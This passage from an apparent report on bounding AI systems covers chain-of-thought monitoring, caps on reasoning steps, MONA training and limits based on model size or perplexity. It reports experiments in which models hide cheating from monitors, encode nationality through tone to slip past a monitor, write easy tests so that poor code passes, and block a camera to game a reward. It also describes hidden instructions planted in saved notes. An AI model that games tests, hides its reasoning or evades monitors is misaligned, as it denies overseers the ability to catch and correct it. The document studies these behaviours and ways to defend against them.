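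Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the company cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought and had worked to preserve it since its first reasoning models. He and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited its use of loops to keep the reasoning legible. This in effect confirms that it uses some, although Pachocki left the design details for later. He expected monitoring to become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Pachocki had a particular stake in the question. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 position paper that asked developers to measure and report monitorability, and that the EU's code of practice now calls for them to file this information with the EU's AI Office.

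The evidence since then supports part of each position. OpenAI's November study, which Pachocki co-authored, found that lower perplexity improves unwritten reasoning, so monitoring would probably have become harder even without loops. But it also found that some architectural changes have the same effect, as the critics feared. Subramani suspects that loops help a great deal even when they add little depth, because they give a model several chances to retrieve a fact from its early layers. Outsiders can't test this hypothesis on Astra without knowing how the model works.

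### What still has to pass through text

The architecture still requires models to write out some of their reasoning. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra had to do programming work while secretly solving a hard mathematics problem. OpenAI chose problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that read its reasoning and actions always noticed. Neither Astra nor Sol showed any ability to hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks a model can do without a chain of thought.

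This result is consistent with Korbak and colleagues' argument that hard enough tasks require written working. However, OpenAI picked the problems because Astra needed text to solve them, so the result can't show how many real tasks require it. The time horizons suggest that the number is falling. Sol would probably have needed to write to solve a competition problem that takes a person 15 minutes, while Astra may well solve it without writing.

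The text that remains is also getting harder to read. AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than Sol, with more unclear phrases, though people can still generally follow it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests of several models, many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) predicts that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now gives it.

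Training may reverse some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, which is how much reading the chain reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. Monitorability improved in all three kinds of test model whose chains had become harder to monitor. The reward needs no monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to produce chains that score well with one. But it is a soft limit, like other training, because it acts on what a model tends to write. A model that has learned to explain itself could presumably still solve a short problem without doing so.

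### What this means for one short call

Suppose the payments desk had approved its system because it judged each call too short for the model to plan anything. With Sol, that might have been reasonable. Checking an invoice takes a clerk about two minutes, and Sol could do little more than that in a call that returns one word without written reasoning. If the company then switches to Astra, the prompt, the code and the three permitted answers stay the same, but the model may be able to do eight or nine times as much work in choosing an answer. It could then think through, in a single call, a fraud that would take a person 20 minutes to work out.

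Models might still be unable to scheme without writing. Competition mathematics is a poor guide to how well a model can scheme, and Astra's trouble with long chains of facts suggests that plans with many dependent steps remain difficult. Subramani guesses that deliberately failing a test takes between zero and three steps if nobody is checking closely, and that escaping from a company's control would take many. The desk is most exposed to simple decisions, such as answering "pay" instead of "ask".

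Because a model keeps no memory between calls, a thousand calls in separate contexts, each with half an hour's worth of unwritten work, don't amount to 500 hours of connected planning. They would if the scaffold passed notes between them, but people could then read those notes.

The limits on input, output and money hold whatever the horizon is. However much Astra works out, it can't use a record it never received, choose a fourth answer or pay more than the daily cap. The assumption that a short call means little thought depends on the horizon, so the company has to retest it whenever it changes models, preferably on its own invoices. Making calls shorter doesn't replace that test, because it also removes text in which a monitor might have seen a problem.

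## Capping the number of inference steps

Software outside a model can count the model's steps and stop it at a fixed number. This cap limits cost, ends loops and leaves fewer steps in which mistakes can build up. It can also cut off checks that would have caught a mistake, and it makes monitoring harder because a model that has to be brief produces less text to review.

### What a cap can count

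| What the software counts | How it enforces the cap | What the cap misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens in one call | The program that runs the model stops it at the limit | Work inside each forward pass |
| Calls or tool uses in one task | The scaffold refuses the next request | How much each tool use does |
| Running time | A separate timer ends the process | The amount of reasoning, which depends on how busy the servers are |
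| Tasks before the context is cleared | The scaffold starts a new conversation | Anything the model has saved elsewhere |

A system may need several of these caps. For example, an agent waiting for a broken tool uses no tokens and makes no calls, so only a time limit would end the wait.

The software also needs a rule for unfinished work. It can cut the reply off and return the partial text, as happened in Fan's tests when Claude Haiku 4.5 hit its limit before reaching an answer. It can also make the model answer at once or pass the task to a person. On the payments desk, a reply that stops halfway contains none of the three permitted answers, so the scaffold can treat it as "ask". Forcing an answer is riskier, because a "pay" from a half-finished check looks the same as one from a complete check.

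Stopping an agent is harder once it has begun to act. If the desk's agent reaches its limit after marking an invoice as paid but before sending the money, the company's records are wrong. It is safer for the agent to prepare its changes and for ordinary software to carry them out together at the end. *UniT* (2026) applies reasoning budgets to image generation, where exceeding the limit is less serious. If the model makes more images than its budget allows, the software keeps the one from the last permitted round and can safely discard any later ones, which it could not do with payments.

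### Budget forcing

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known way to cap reasoning tokens, called budget forcing, in *s1*. They trained an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, then used budget forcing to control how long it reasoned. A reasoning model normally writes a special marker when it stops thinking and starts its answer. When their model reached its limit, the software inserted this marker, so the model had to give its best answer so far. To get more reasoning, the software blocked the marker and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" it reread the word and found three.

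Muennighoff and colleagues compared forcing with simply telling the model its limit, using the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students.

| Token limit | Tokens used, told only | Accuracy, told only | Tokens used, forced | Accuracy, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 7,939 | 26.7% | 1,024 | 3.3% |
| 2,048 | 7,158 | 30.0% | 2,048 | 30.0% |
| 4,096 | 8,263 | 33.3% | 4,031 | 33.3% |
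| 8,192 | 7,108 | 33.3% | 5,664 | 33.3% |
| 16,384 | 7,500 | 40.0% | 6,330 | 40.0% |

The model mostly failed to follow instructions of this kind, even though it had been trained on them. When it was told to stop by 1,024 tokens, it wrote nearly eight times as many. Forcing kept the output within every limit, and it didn't reduce accuracy at limits of 2,048 tokens or more. At 1,024 tokens, the number of solved problems fell from nine to one. With so few problems, small differences in the table mean little, but that drop is too large to be chance. A developer who tests one cap can't assume that a slightly tighter one will work nearly as well.

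In tests by Muennighoff and colleagues, capping the number of reasoning steps worked less well than capping tokens. When asked to use at most 16 steps, the model used 123 on average and sometimes continued its countdown into negative numbers. When the software stopped the countdown at zero, the model wrote longer steps, averaging 96 tokens each with a limit of 16 steps, compared with 56 with a limit of 256. A cap on tool uses also doesn't limit how much is done in each use. If a payment tool accepts a list, an agent allowed to use it once can still make 50 payments.

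Muennighoff and colleagues also tried discarding every attempt that ran too long and starting again. It took an average of 655 attempts per problem to get one under 3,500 tokens. Accuracy was higher with tight limits than with loose ones. They suspect that short attempts are usually on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. If so, a model that hits its cap is more likely than usual to be wrong, which is a reason to give the case to a person instead of forcing the model to answer.

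Many providers offer effort settings such as low, medium and high, which are soft limits rather than exact ones. OpenAI's documentation, as Muennighoff and colleagues quote it, said only that reducing effort "can" result in fewer reasoning tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues imitated an effort setting with prompts, but when they asked their model to think briefly, it used more tokens on the AIME problems (8,033, up from 6,109 without the request) and its accuracy fell from 50% to 30%. Models trained to follow an effort setting presumably do better. Some developers also offer a mode without explicit reasoning. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 has separate chat and reasoning modes, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

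### Training a model to keep to a length

A model can learn to fit its reasoning to a budget. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added a target length to each practice problem and used the reward

R = C − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3, so a correct answer of the wrong length still earns more than a wrong answer of the right length, unless the miss is very large. A second version of the model, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum and can stop sooner.

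The models were small, with 1.5 billion parameters. With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, they scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than the same base model under budget forcing. They had learned to write short solutions, whereas budget forcing often cut off long ones. Short budgets still reduced accuracy. On the 2025 AIME, the exact-length model solved 22.5% of problems with its full budget and 12.3% with 1,024 tokens.

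In one of Aggarwal and Welleck's examples, the model had to add 104,976 and 186,624 to solve a problem. With a budget of 512 tokens, it incorrectly wrote 391,600 and based its final answer on that. With 3,600 tokens, it got the correct sum, 291,600, checked the rest of the calculation and solved the problem. Across many replies, words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent at 4,096 tokens as at 512.

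Training of this kind does not guarantee the length. The average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics, but about 21% off on general reasoning and 41% off on general knowledge, which the length training had not covered. The average also understates the error in single replies, because replies that are too long cancel out replies that are too short. The typical error for a single mathematics reply was about 18%. Training works well with a forced stop set a little above the budget, because training gets most replies to finish within the budget and the stop ends the rest. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger model trained with Aggarwal and Welleck's rewards, on budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

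### How errors build up over a run

Caps on calls and tool uses matter most for agents, which may take hundreds of steps on one task. If each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins the task, then a run of n steps succeeds with probability

P = p^n

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
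| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The same formula gives the longest run that meets a target. If a company wants 95% of runs to succeed, it can allow at most ln 0.95 / ln p steps, which is 5 steps if each step is 99% reliable and 51 if each is 99.9% reliable.

Real runs can succeed more often than this because a model can correct its own mistakes. If it finds and repairs nine errors in ten, steps that are 99% reliable become effectively 99.9% reliable, and the success rate of 100-step runs rises from 37% to 90%. A tight token cap can undo this gain by leaving the model too few tokens to check for errors.

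Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the emails are routine and steps never fail on them, while each step is 98% reliable on the other half. Steps are still 99% reliable on average, but 57% of 100-step runs succeed, because the failures are concentrated in the hard half.

Measured success rates can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. The curve that put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at 18.7 minutes also implies that it solves about 25% of two-hour problems. If the risk of failure were the same for every minute of human work, it would solve about 1%. On Subramani's chains of facts, success fell faster than the formula predicts. Astra got 70% at four steps, which would imply 59% at six, but it got 20%. Both tests measure single answers, not long runs by agents, and the longer chains may have contained harder facts. Still, the results suggest that it is risky to measure reliability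 at one length and use it to calculate reliability at another.

An early misunderstanding in an agent's run often leads to later errors because it stays in the context. Capping the number of tasks per context limits how many tasks it can affect. Suppose each email at the payments desk has a 0.1% chance of causing a misunderstanding that affects that email and every later one until the scaffold clears the context. If the scaffold never clears it, about 368 of a day's 1,000 emails are affected on average. Clearing it every 50 emails reduces this to about 25, and clearing it after every email reduces it to one.

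### Short reasoning is harder to monitor

These calculations favour short runs, but monitoring favours long written reasoning. The main evidence is in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) and the accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI built 13 evaluations, with 24 test environments between them, of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that this changed the model's behaviour.
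- Process tests use problems with only a few possible routes to a solution, such as a proof that needs one of certain theorems, and ask whether the monitor can tell which route the model took.
- Outcome-property tests ask whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The score, called g-mean², is the product of the two rates described for the Astra tests: real cases caught and other cases correctly cleared.

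Monitors did better when models reasoned for longer. In almost every setting, they also did much better when they read the chain of thought than when they read only actions and answers. The results were generally good, but there were exceptions, such as very low monitorability on a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear.

OpenAI then compared running a large model briefly with running a small model for longer. It trained models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, gave them all the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding, and ran each at several levels of effort. A smaller model at higher effort could come close to the ability of a larger one at low effort and was easier to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the small loss of capability and the extra computation at inference that come with using the smaller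 model.

Perhaps a larger model needs to write less because it does more work in each forward pass. The evidence is limited, though, because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the smaller models might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. The comparison also leaves out waiting time, which matters to a customer even if the task takes little computation.

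When a system has to keep its reasoning short, follow-up questions can recover some of the missing information. OpenAI kept the original exchange in the context and asked the model, for example, whether it had used a hint meaningfully. This helped most when reasoning effort was low. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought, and monitors that saw only the model's answer to the follow-up improved less. The payments desk could ask such questions about a random sample of decisions, or about every large payment, without lengthening the other calls.

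### What compression removes and how to restore it

Every token costs money, so developers have a reason to shorten reasoning. Bakker and Anwar measured the effect of shortening it by training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to reach correct answers in fewer tokens. A second model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning needed for the answer) and on legibility. The score is the geometric mean of the two ratings.

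| Test | Before compression | After 100 training steps | After 200 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| General knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

The losses were modest, and the reasoning remained mostly complete and readable. But the score kept falling as training continued, and the tests included no model with anything to hide.

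Bakker and Anwar then tried to repair the damage with their reward for informative reasoning. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for the i-th pair is

r(i) = (1 / length of o(i)) × [ ln P(o(i) | z(i)) − ln( average of P(o(i) | z(k)) over all k ) ]

where z(i) is the chain, o(i) is the output that followed it, and the average covers every chain written for that prompt. If the output is just as likely after any of the chains, the reward is zero, because reading this one reveals nothing about it. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.4 on average, the bracket equals ln 2, or about 0.69. The training concentrates on the least informative chains. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain, to discourage it from giving ordinary sentences a private meaning.

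On the science test, this recovered 56.3% of the lost score and kept 80.2% of the savings in tokens. It recovered less of the lost score on the other tests, 42.4% on MMLU-Pro and 23.6% on AIME. So developers can get reasoning that is both fairly short and fairly informative, but they can't yet maximize both at once.

A second experiment suggests that length alone does little to make reasoning useful to a monitor. Bakker and Anwar trained a smaller model to cheat on coding tests while hiding this from a monitor, which then caught only 1.4% of the cheating. After the repair training, the monitor caught 37.4%, and its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. When they instead rewarded the model just for writing more, until its reasoning was about as long as the repaired model's, the monitor caught 3.9% of the cheating. A large token budget lets a model explain itself more fully, but a model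 that has learned to hide something can use the extra tokens for harmless text.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested three other kinds of training for monitorability, including direct rewards based on a monitor's verdicts. Scores generally improved, but by amounts that varied with the method, model and monitor. The paper's two ways of scoring sometimes led to different conclusions about the same task.

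### Limiting how far ahead training looks

All the caps above apply while a system runs. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a cap that applies during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it, so a model can learn to set something up in one step and profit from it several steps later. This is useful for winning games, but it also teaches a model to exploit flaws in the reward, which researchers call reward hacking. Under MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), training credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's opinion of it:

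Ordinary training: r(i) + r(i+1) + … + r(T)

MONA: r(i) + a(i)

Here r(i) is the reward at step i, T is the last step, and a(i) is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer judges this without seeing what happens. A model can therefore still learn long plans, but only from the approval of an overseer who can see why each step is sensible.

In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a Gemini model processed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone,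 describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. The monitor did not detect this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not change its decisions.

In a second experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it wrote correct but very easy tests, then poor code that passed them. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but better on a separate set that it never saw. The third experiment used a simple grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Agents with ordinary training learned to block the camera and score twice, but MONA agents did not.

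MONA reduces reward hacking but also makes agents less capable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who did not understand the move would not have approved it, so a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn it. Because of this loss of ability, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could still detect and correct. They intended it for later systems whose plans people can't reliably judge. Letting training look further ahead is a possible compromise. In the grid game, this improved performance but made reward hacking more likely.

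The method requires approval that doesn't depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application, the hidden signals about nationality returned. Getting good approval without using results may be the harder problem. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the released data for the grid game to confirm that agents hacked the reward in 91.5% of runs with ordinary training and in none with MONA. He then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The best agent still never hacked the reward, but it completed the task properly in only 11.9% of runs, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath's agents trained for a few thousand steps at most, whereas the original ones trained for about a million, so longer training might close much of the gap.

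MONA is a soft limit because it removes a reason to learn long schemes but doesn't stop a model from carrying one out. A model might still have learned during pretraining to plan ahead. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results, so developers have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge.

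On the payments desk, one call might summarise an invoice and a second decide whether to pay it. If training rewarded the first call whenever the invoice was paid without a query, the model could learn to leave out details that lead to questions. Under MONA, the first call's reward would depend on a clerk's opinion of the summary, whatever the second call decided.

### Caps on the payments desk

Suppose the desk allows each email 2,000 reasoning tokens, three tool uses (to look up the supplier, the order and the delivery) and one minute. It starts every email in a fresh context and answers "ask" if the model reaches any limit. The model can then use at most two million reasoning tokens a day, so the company knows its largest possible bill in advance. To choose the token limit, staff can run last month's emails without one and see how many reasoning tokens each email uses. If 99% finish within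 2,000 tokens, the limit will send about ten emails a day to a person. A limit of 500 might save a little money, but it would send more emails to staff and leave the model fewer tokens to check its sums. The desk should set the limit well above the usual length, so that it mostly stops the model when it is stuck in a loop.

A fraudster may try to trigger the cap on purpose. An invoice full of contradictory figures could keep the model reasoning until it runs out of tokens, and several hundred of them would overload the staff. A tired clerk might then approve a false invoice that the model would have held. The desk can reduce this risk by limiting how many emails from one sender reach the staff's queue each day and holding the rest.

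Saved notes can make the caps ineffective. Suppose a developer lets the model write a short note after each email and read it before the next one, so that it remembers which suppliers have agreed to discounts. Each call stays within 2,000 tokens, but 1,000 calls linked by notes form one chain of up to two million tokens. If a note contains a misunderstanding, or a hidden instruction to trust later mail from the same sender, it remains after the context is cleared. People can read the notes, but someone has to take the time to do so. A safer memory is a table with only fixed fields, such as a supplier's number and a discount between 0 and 100%, where a person checks each new entry before the model uses it.

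Repeated runs also weaken a cap by giving a rare mistake more chances to happen. If the model wrongly answers "pay" to a particular false invoice 2% of the time, independently on each attempt, a fraudster who sends it 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one "pay". The scaffold can cause the same problem if it automatically retries whenever a call hits its limit. The desk should therefore count attempts per invoice, not per call, and send any repeat to a person. Since a fraudster can easily change the invoice number, the software should count attempts against the purchase order in the company's own records.

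## Limiting the size and knowledge of the model

A cap on steps doesn't change what a model can do in each step. That depends partly on the model's size, which developers measure by its number of parameters, or weights. A company can enforce a size limit exactly, because prompts can't change how many parameters a model has. But companies care about what a model knows and can do, and the parameter count limits those only loosely.

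### What a parameter count limits

The number of parameters in a model limits how many facts it can store. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites measurements of about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The year in which a university opened takes about nine bits, because there are roughly 500 plausible years and the right one can't be worked out by reasoning. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, or about 1.5 billion such years if it stored nothing else. The real number is lower because the model also needs parameters for grammar and reasoning.

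Li measured how knowledge grows with size by asking 93 open models 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some of the hardest questions were about a little-known computer scientist's field and one piece of their work, and even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't answer these reliably. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, so going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters added about as much as going from 10 billion to 100 billion. A size limit therefore removes obscure facts first and leaves the common ones.

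Limiting a model's size doesn't keep particular secrets out of it. At 53 bits each, about 38 million card numbers would fit into a model with 1 billion parameters. A small model trained on customer files may memorise them, and the only way to rule that out is to exclude the files from the training data.

Making a model smaller also limits how much reasoning it can do without writing it out, but only weakly. Redwood Research estimates that a model's depth grows with the fourth root of the parameters it uses per token, so a model that uses one-sixteenth as many parameters per token would still have about half the depth.

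A size limit does not bound total work unless it is combined with caps on tokens and calls. A network does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a 7-billion-parameter model that writes 100,000 tokens does as much arithmetic as a 700-billion-parameter model that writes 1,000. The results won't be equally good, but in OpenAI's monitorability tests a smaller model could make up much of the difference by reasoning for longer.

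### Total and active parameters

A size limit must also specify which parameters count. For each token, a mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its many alternative blocks, called experts. Gemma 4 26B A4B, for example, has 26 billion parameters in total, of which about 4 billion are active for each token. The active count determines how much computation each token takes, while the total determines how much the model can store. In Li's tests of such models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual knowledge, and active parameters explained 41%. A developer could keep adding knowledge by adding experts if the limit counted only active parameters.

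Delcourt, Baek and colleagues point out in their work on restricting models to one domain that the experts, despite their name, do not specialize in subjects. A model therefore has no chemistry expert that an operator could delete to remove its knowledge of chemistry.

Outsiders would struggle to check a size limit on closed models, since the leading companies don't publish parameter counts. Li's questions give an estimate, because a model that can answer many questions about obscure facts must have enough parameters to store them. But the 90% interval extends about threefold in each direction, so a model estimated at 100 billion parameters could plausibly have from 33 billion to 300 billion. The estimate will also be too low for a model that refuses to answer some questions.

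### Why a fixed size is a moving limit

Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number of parameters. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), by a group at Tsinghua University, measures this as capability density, the number of parameters a reference model would need to do equally well, divided by the number the model actually has. The group fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density reached by each date:

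ln ρ = A × t + B

where ρ is the density, t is time, and A and B come from the data. Density then doubles every (ln 2)/A months. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) gives the doubling time as about 3.3 months, from a fit to 29 open base models.

If that pace held, a limit of 7 billion parameters would allow models equivalent to today's 87-billion-parameter models after one year and today's trillion-parameter models after two. That pace may well be too fast. Li repeats a comparison often quoted alongside the law, that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on standard benchmarks. A tenfold gain in three years means a doubling every 11 months, whereas the law would predict a gain of more than a thousandfold. Scores near the top of a benchmark can hide some improvement, and *Densing Law of LLMs* concedes that nobody can yet measure a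 model's absolute ability. Even at the slower pace, a size limit would be badly out of date within a few years.

Li's results show that the law doesn't hold for facts. If it did, scores on the obscure questions should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year among models of a given size. Across 100 open models with known release dates, the rise was about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Better training can improve reasoning without making a model larger, but storing a fact that the model can't derive still takes up capacity. Fixing a model's size therefore puts a fairly stable limit on what it knows, but not on how well it reasons.

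### Distillation

One way that small models improve is by learning from large ones, which developers call distillation. The large model, or teacher, answers many prompts, and the small one, or student, trains to give the same answers. If the developer has the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn to match those by minimising

loss = −Σ p(w) ln q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. For an invoice slightly above its order, a teacher might give "pay" 0.55, "ask" 0.40 and "hold" 0.05. A clerk's label would say only "pay". The student also learns from the teacher that the case was close.

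A student model can't store all the facts its larger teacher can. At 2 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter teacher could hold up to 2 trillion bits of facts, and a 7-billion-parameter student up to 14 billion. But skills transfer much better than facts, so limiting the size of the models in use does little to limit their ability while someone is still training larger teachers.

A student model may also learn its teacher's mistakes. Li could distinguish related models from independent ones partly by checking whether they gave the same wrong answers about rare facts. If a company uses a student for a first check and its teacher for a second, both checks are likely to miss some of the same errors.

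### The case for small models in agents

Most of the argument for small models has been about cost. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) observes that agent developers usually send every request to one large general model, although most requests are fairly simple. It argues that small models should handle the simple ones and outlines how to convert an existing system. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, agrees that small models should be the default, since tool calls and structured output rarely need broad knowledge. It recommends larger models for reasoning over many steps, combining long documents and making judgements that affect safety.

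Results from 2026 support the survey's exceptions and suggest others. Small models have had trouble with fixed formats and fixed rules, which are supposed to suit them. In Fan's mathematics tests, a strict format hurt the small Claude Haiku 4.5 but not the larger Sonnet 4.6, and in *Concordat* Haiku sometimes broke the confirmation rule under pressure. Both remedies changed the system around the model. The first let Haiku reason freely before formatting its answer, and the second withheld the tools until the customer had agreed. Small models can do much of an agent's work, but they need the other bounds more than large models do.

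Using a small model can also improve security. At one byte per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters is a 3-gigabyte file. A company can run it on an ordinary computer with no outside connection, so its invoices never reach a model provider.

### Removing knowledge before training

A developer who is worried about one kind of knowledge can leave it out of the training data and keep the model large. This is more thorough than training a finished model to refuse, because refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights. Delcourt and colleagues note that people can often recover harmful knowledge from models fine-tuned for safety.

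Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored 48 points higher after the removal.

Li's distinction between facts and skills may explain why the effect was so small. A model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a password, if nothing in its training contained it. Hacking is mostly a skill, much of which is reading code closely and noticing what its author overlooked. A model that learns to program well will learn a good deal of that from harmless examples. Removal should therefore work best for dangerous knowledge that consists of particular details, if the developer finds every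 copy. It offers no protection if the model can look the details up, for example with a search tool.

### Keeping a general model to one subject

Most companies can't choose what goes into training, so they start from a finished general model and want it to answer only questions about one subject, such as invoices. Delcourt and colleagues tested three ways to restrict a model to one subject, using two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. Each model had to answer the science and technology questions from a standard multiple-choice test and decline the rest. Before any restriction, the smaller model got 33% of the science questions right and the larger one got 48%.

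Instructions in the prompt often lowered accuracy without keeping the model to the permitted subjects. Fine-tuning worked better, but it only modestly reduced accuracy on the forbidden subjects. The best method used a classifier applied to the model's internal state while it processes the question. A simple classifier could tell science questions from others more than 90% of the time, and it greatly reduced off-topic answers with little effect on permitted ones.

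Delcourt and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments were small, though the results fit an earlier study by Yunis and colleagues, who also found that internal classifiers were strong but tended to refuse legitimate questions. Such a classifier is still a filter, and at 90% accuracy it would misjudge 100 of the payments desk's 1,000 daily emails. An attacker could look for wording that it misjudges, and the forbidden knowledge stays in the model. Where a task allows it, a short list of permitted answers restricts the subject far more reliably, because a model that can say only "pay", "hold" or "ask" can't give legal advice.

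### Perplexity as a shared limit

If size is a poor guide to ability, developers could instead limit a measure of ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki proposes using perplexity. He argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly draw on intelligence that comes from a single process, training a network to predict a very large body of text. If so, a base model's perplexity would track its general ability regardless of its size or how much of its development was done by AI systems.

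Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures for log-perplexity, which is the pretraining loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is equivalent to choosing among about 2.1 equally likely tokens instead of 2.7. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70.

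*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length a proposal that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a method to replace reading chains of thought. That milestone suits a limit on perplexity because models with lower perplexity tend to do more reasoning that they don't write out.

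Models could soon reach such a limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models. It fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take two years and nine months at the old rate and under five months at the new one.

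Limits on computing power, the usual alternative to limits on size, have the same weakness. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks how better software lets developers reach a given ability with less computation. Anthropic disclosed in December that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because it is an average per token and companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, but one divides it into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted limit would stop Anthropic first. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, and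 OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for it was easy. The companies would also have to test on the same text, which they don't do at present.

Knowing where to put the limit is harder. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which value.

### Kaplan's reply

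Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he found three drawbacks in loss as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. He compared the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index of ability. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures:

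| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the most capable of the four. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates a minimum for its capabilities, but not a maximum.

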